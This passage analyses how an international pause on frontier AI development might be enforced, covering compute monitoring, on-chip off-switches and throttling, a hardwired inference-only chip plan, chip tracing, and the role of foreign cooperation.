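A pause would probably slow this progress, because researchers test many of their ideas in large experiments that it would forbid. But Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some research to hold back AI for more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This monitoring is intrusive, though, and would accomplish much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

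### Why the starting level matters

If a pause begins when models are more capable, a violator may need less work to build a dangerous model. The violator could use an existing model to help with research, or improve a copy of it instead of training a new one from scratch. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If existing models can automate AI research, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, and look for much smaller clusters.

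*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models AI development as speeding up as AI does more of the research. At full speed, a leading company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. A company that cheated on a pause begun at the halfway point, with the same resources, would therefore need about 3 months to finish, compared with 18 if the pause had begun at the start. These numbers are assumptions for a scenario, and part of the acceleration comes from growing compute. However, each step beyond a higher frontier may need more compute, which would make cheating easier to detect.

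Gan also finds that a pause gets harder to enforce while companies keep adding chips. In his main example, the follower starts six months behind. It would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it can copy less as the gap closes. But its compute doubles every six months, so after two years of pause it could catch up in less than six months. The leader has that long to discover the breach and respond, and a shorter deadline requires more monitoring. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to at least one of the two countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost 32 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries couldn't sustain an agreement.

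These dates are much more precise than the assumptions behind them, which include how much each country values a pause. The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates, and it gives governments a reason to limit the chip supply during a pause even if they trust their inspectors.

### Controls inside the chip

Governments could depend less on detection if chips stopped working without permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each new chip. Each block would check for up-to-date authorization and block essential operations if it found none. An inspector wouldn't have to find a hidden chip of this kind, because it would stop working when its authorization ran out. But the millions of chips already in use don't have these blocks, and whoever issued the authorizations could disable chips used by a competitor or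 by another country's hospitals.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip down instead of switching it off. In simulations of an Nvidia chip, cutting one part of its memory system to an eighth of its normal capacity or speed reduced performance by up to 80 percent. They tested this on inference, so it isn't yet a way to stop training while letting chatbots run. Someone would still need evidence of a breach to decide when to slow the chip.

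### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, published a plan to build a pause into hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips that would run only approved models. Meanwhile, governments would register existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived.

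Training requires certain operations that inference doesn't, and an inference-only chip would restrict them. In one version, the factory permanently etches an approved model's weights into the chip. Since training consists of changing the weights, nobody could use that chip to train a new model, even if they stole it. An approved model could still suggest better training methods, but using them would require other chips.

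The plan extends the idea of a chip production moratorium, which Barnett and colleagues considered in 2025. They argued that rival countries could easily verify that factories had stopped making advanced chips, because these factories are large and there are few of them. The newer plan lets production continue in a safer form, so customers and chipmakers should find it easier to accept.

### Whether 99.9 percent of chips could be found

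Krueger writes that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. His co-author William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that equipment this expensive leaves a long paper trail. A business that buys $10 million of computers has a strong reason to report the purchase to the tax authorities, because it can deduct the cost.

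Public evidence accounts for far less than 99.9 percent of frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owner, or 78 percent, and has identified the buildings that house 15 percent. Governments can demand records that Epoch AI can't, so these numbers are a minimum for what governments could trace. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for. To reach 99.9 percent, governments would have to reduce that number to about 20,000. Smugglers may have brought seven times that many into China in 2024 alone. China could probably find many of those if it wanted to, so reaching 99.9 percent depends heavily on Chinese cooperation.

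A small error in the claim would hardly matter at first. A violator with all 20,000 missing chips in one place would need about two years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's, and the resulting model wouldn't reach today's frontier. Even 200,000 missing chips, or 1 percent, would probably belong to many owners who couldn't easily combine them. But after two years of progress at threefold a year, 20,000 chips could match the result of that two-year run in about 80 days. Governments would therefore need to find most of the missing chips during the pause.

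### Whether it could last a decade

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. They add that passing the frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. With the earlier figures of 300,000 chips needed and 10,000 hidden, a ten-year pause requires

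r ≤ 30^(1/10) ≈ 1.4.

The compute needed could fall by a factor of no more than 1.4 a year, far less than the factor of three at the low end of Barnett's range. New hardware alone can't guarantee such a slow decline, so a ten-year pause would probably need limits on research too.

A violator's hidden chips would also break down over time, and under this plan the owner couldn't buy replacements. If most of them failed within six or seven years, the greatest danger would come in the middle of the pause, when training needed much less computing power but enough old chips still worked. The pause could last a decade, but I wouldn't count on that without strict research limits or a much better way of finding small sites.

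### Cost, timing and foreign cooperation

Chips tied to a single model already exist on a small scale. The first product from the startup Taalas holds a model with 8 billion parameters, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. At the same density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. Independent analysts doubted in August that many businesses would want them. In Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*, Manoj Chandra Jha of Nord-IQ Research warns that if the model becomes obsolete early, so does the chip. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that a pause would solve this problem, because new frontier models would stop replacing old ones. That is reasonable for the frontier, but businesses would still need different chips for different tasks, and couldn't fix a faulty model as easily as they can update software.

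Replacing the existing chips would be expensive if governments did it quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus works out to about $35,000 a chip, so 20.2 million chips at that price would cost about $700 billion. Owners would lose less if they retired each chip at the end of its normal life, but then chips that can train AI models would remain in use for years.

The new chips would also take time, usually two or three years from design to mass production. Existing systems offer only a partial shortcut. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes recent Nvidia and AMD systems that generate answers on specialized chips but still read the user's prompt on general-purpose chips, which can also be used for training. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for verifying what existing chips are doing are unfinished too. In its first years, a hardwired pause would therefore depend on the same inspections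 as any other pause.

A pause would also depend on foreign governments. The Netherlands would have to restrict ASML, Germany the company that makes ASML's mirrors, and Taiwan the factories of TSMC. Each would be asking a major company to give up sales. Wesley Holliday, another co-author, told Nautilus that the ten-year plan assumes both the United States and China want to pause, as long as each can verify that the other is pausing. Fithian thinks that if one refused, the others could slow it down a lot, but that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one.

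In an August article about AI treaties in general, the Washington Free Beacon argues that American power has done more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It says most American allies never built a bomb because they expected the United States to defend them. Washington may have similar influence over the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, which rely on American military support. It has no such influence over China, which would have to want the pause for its own reasons.
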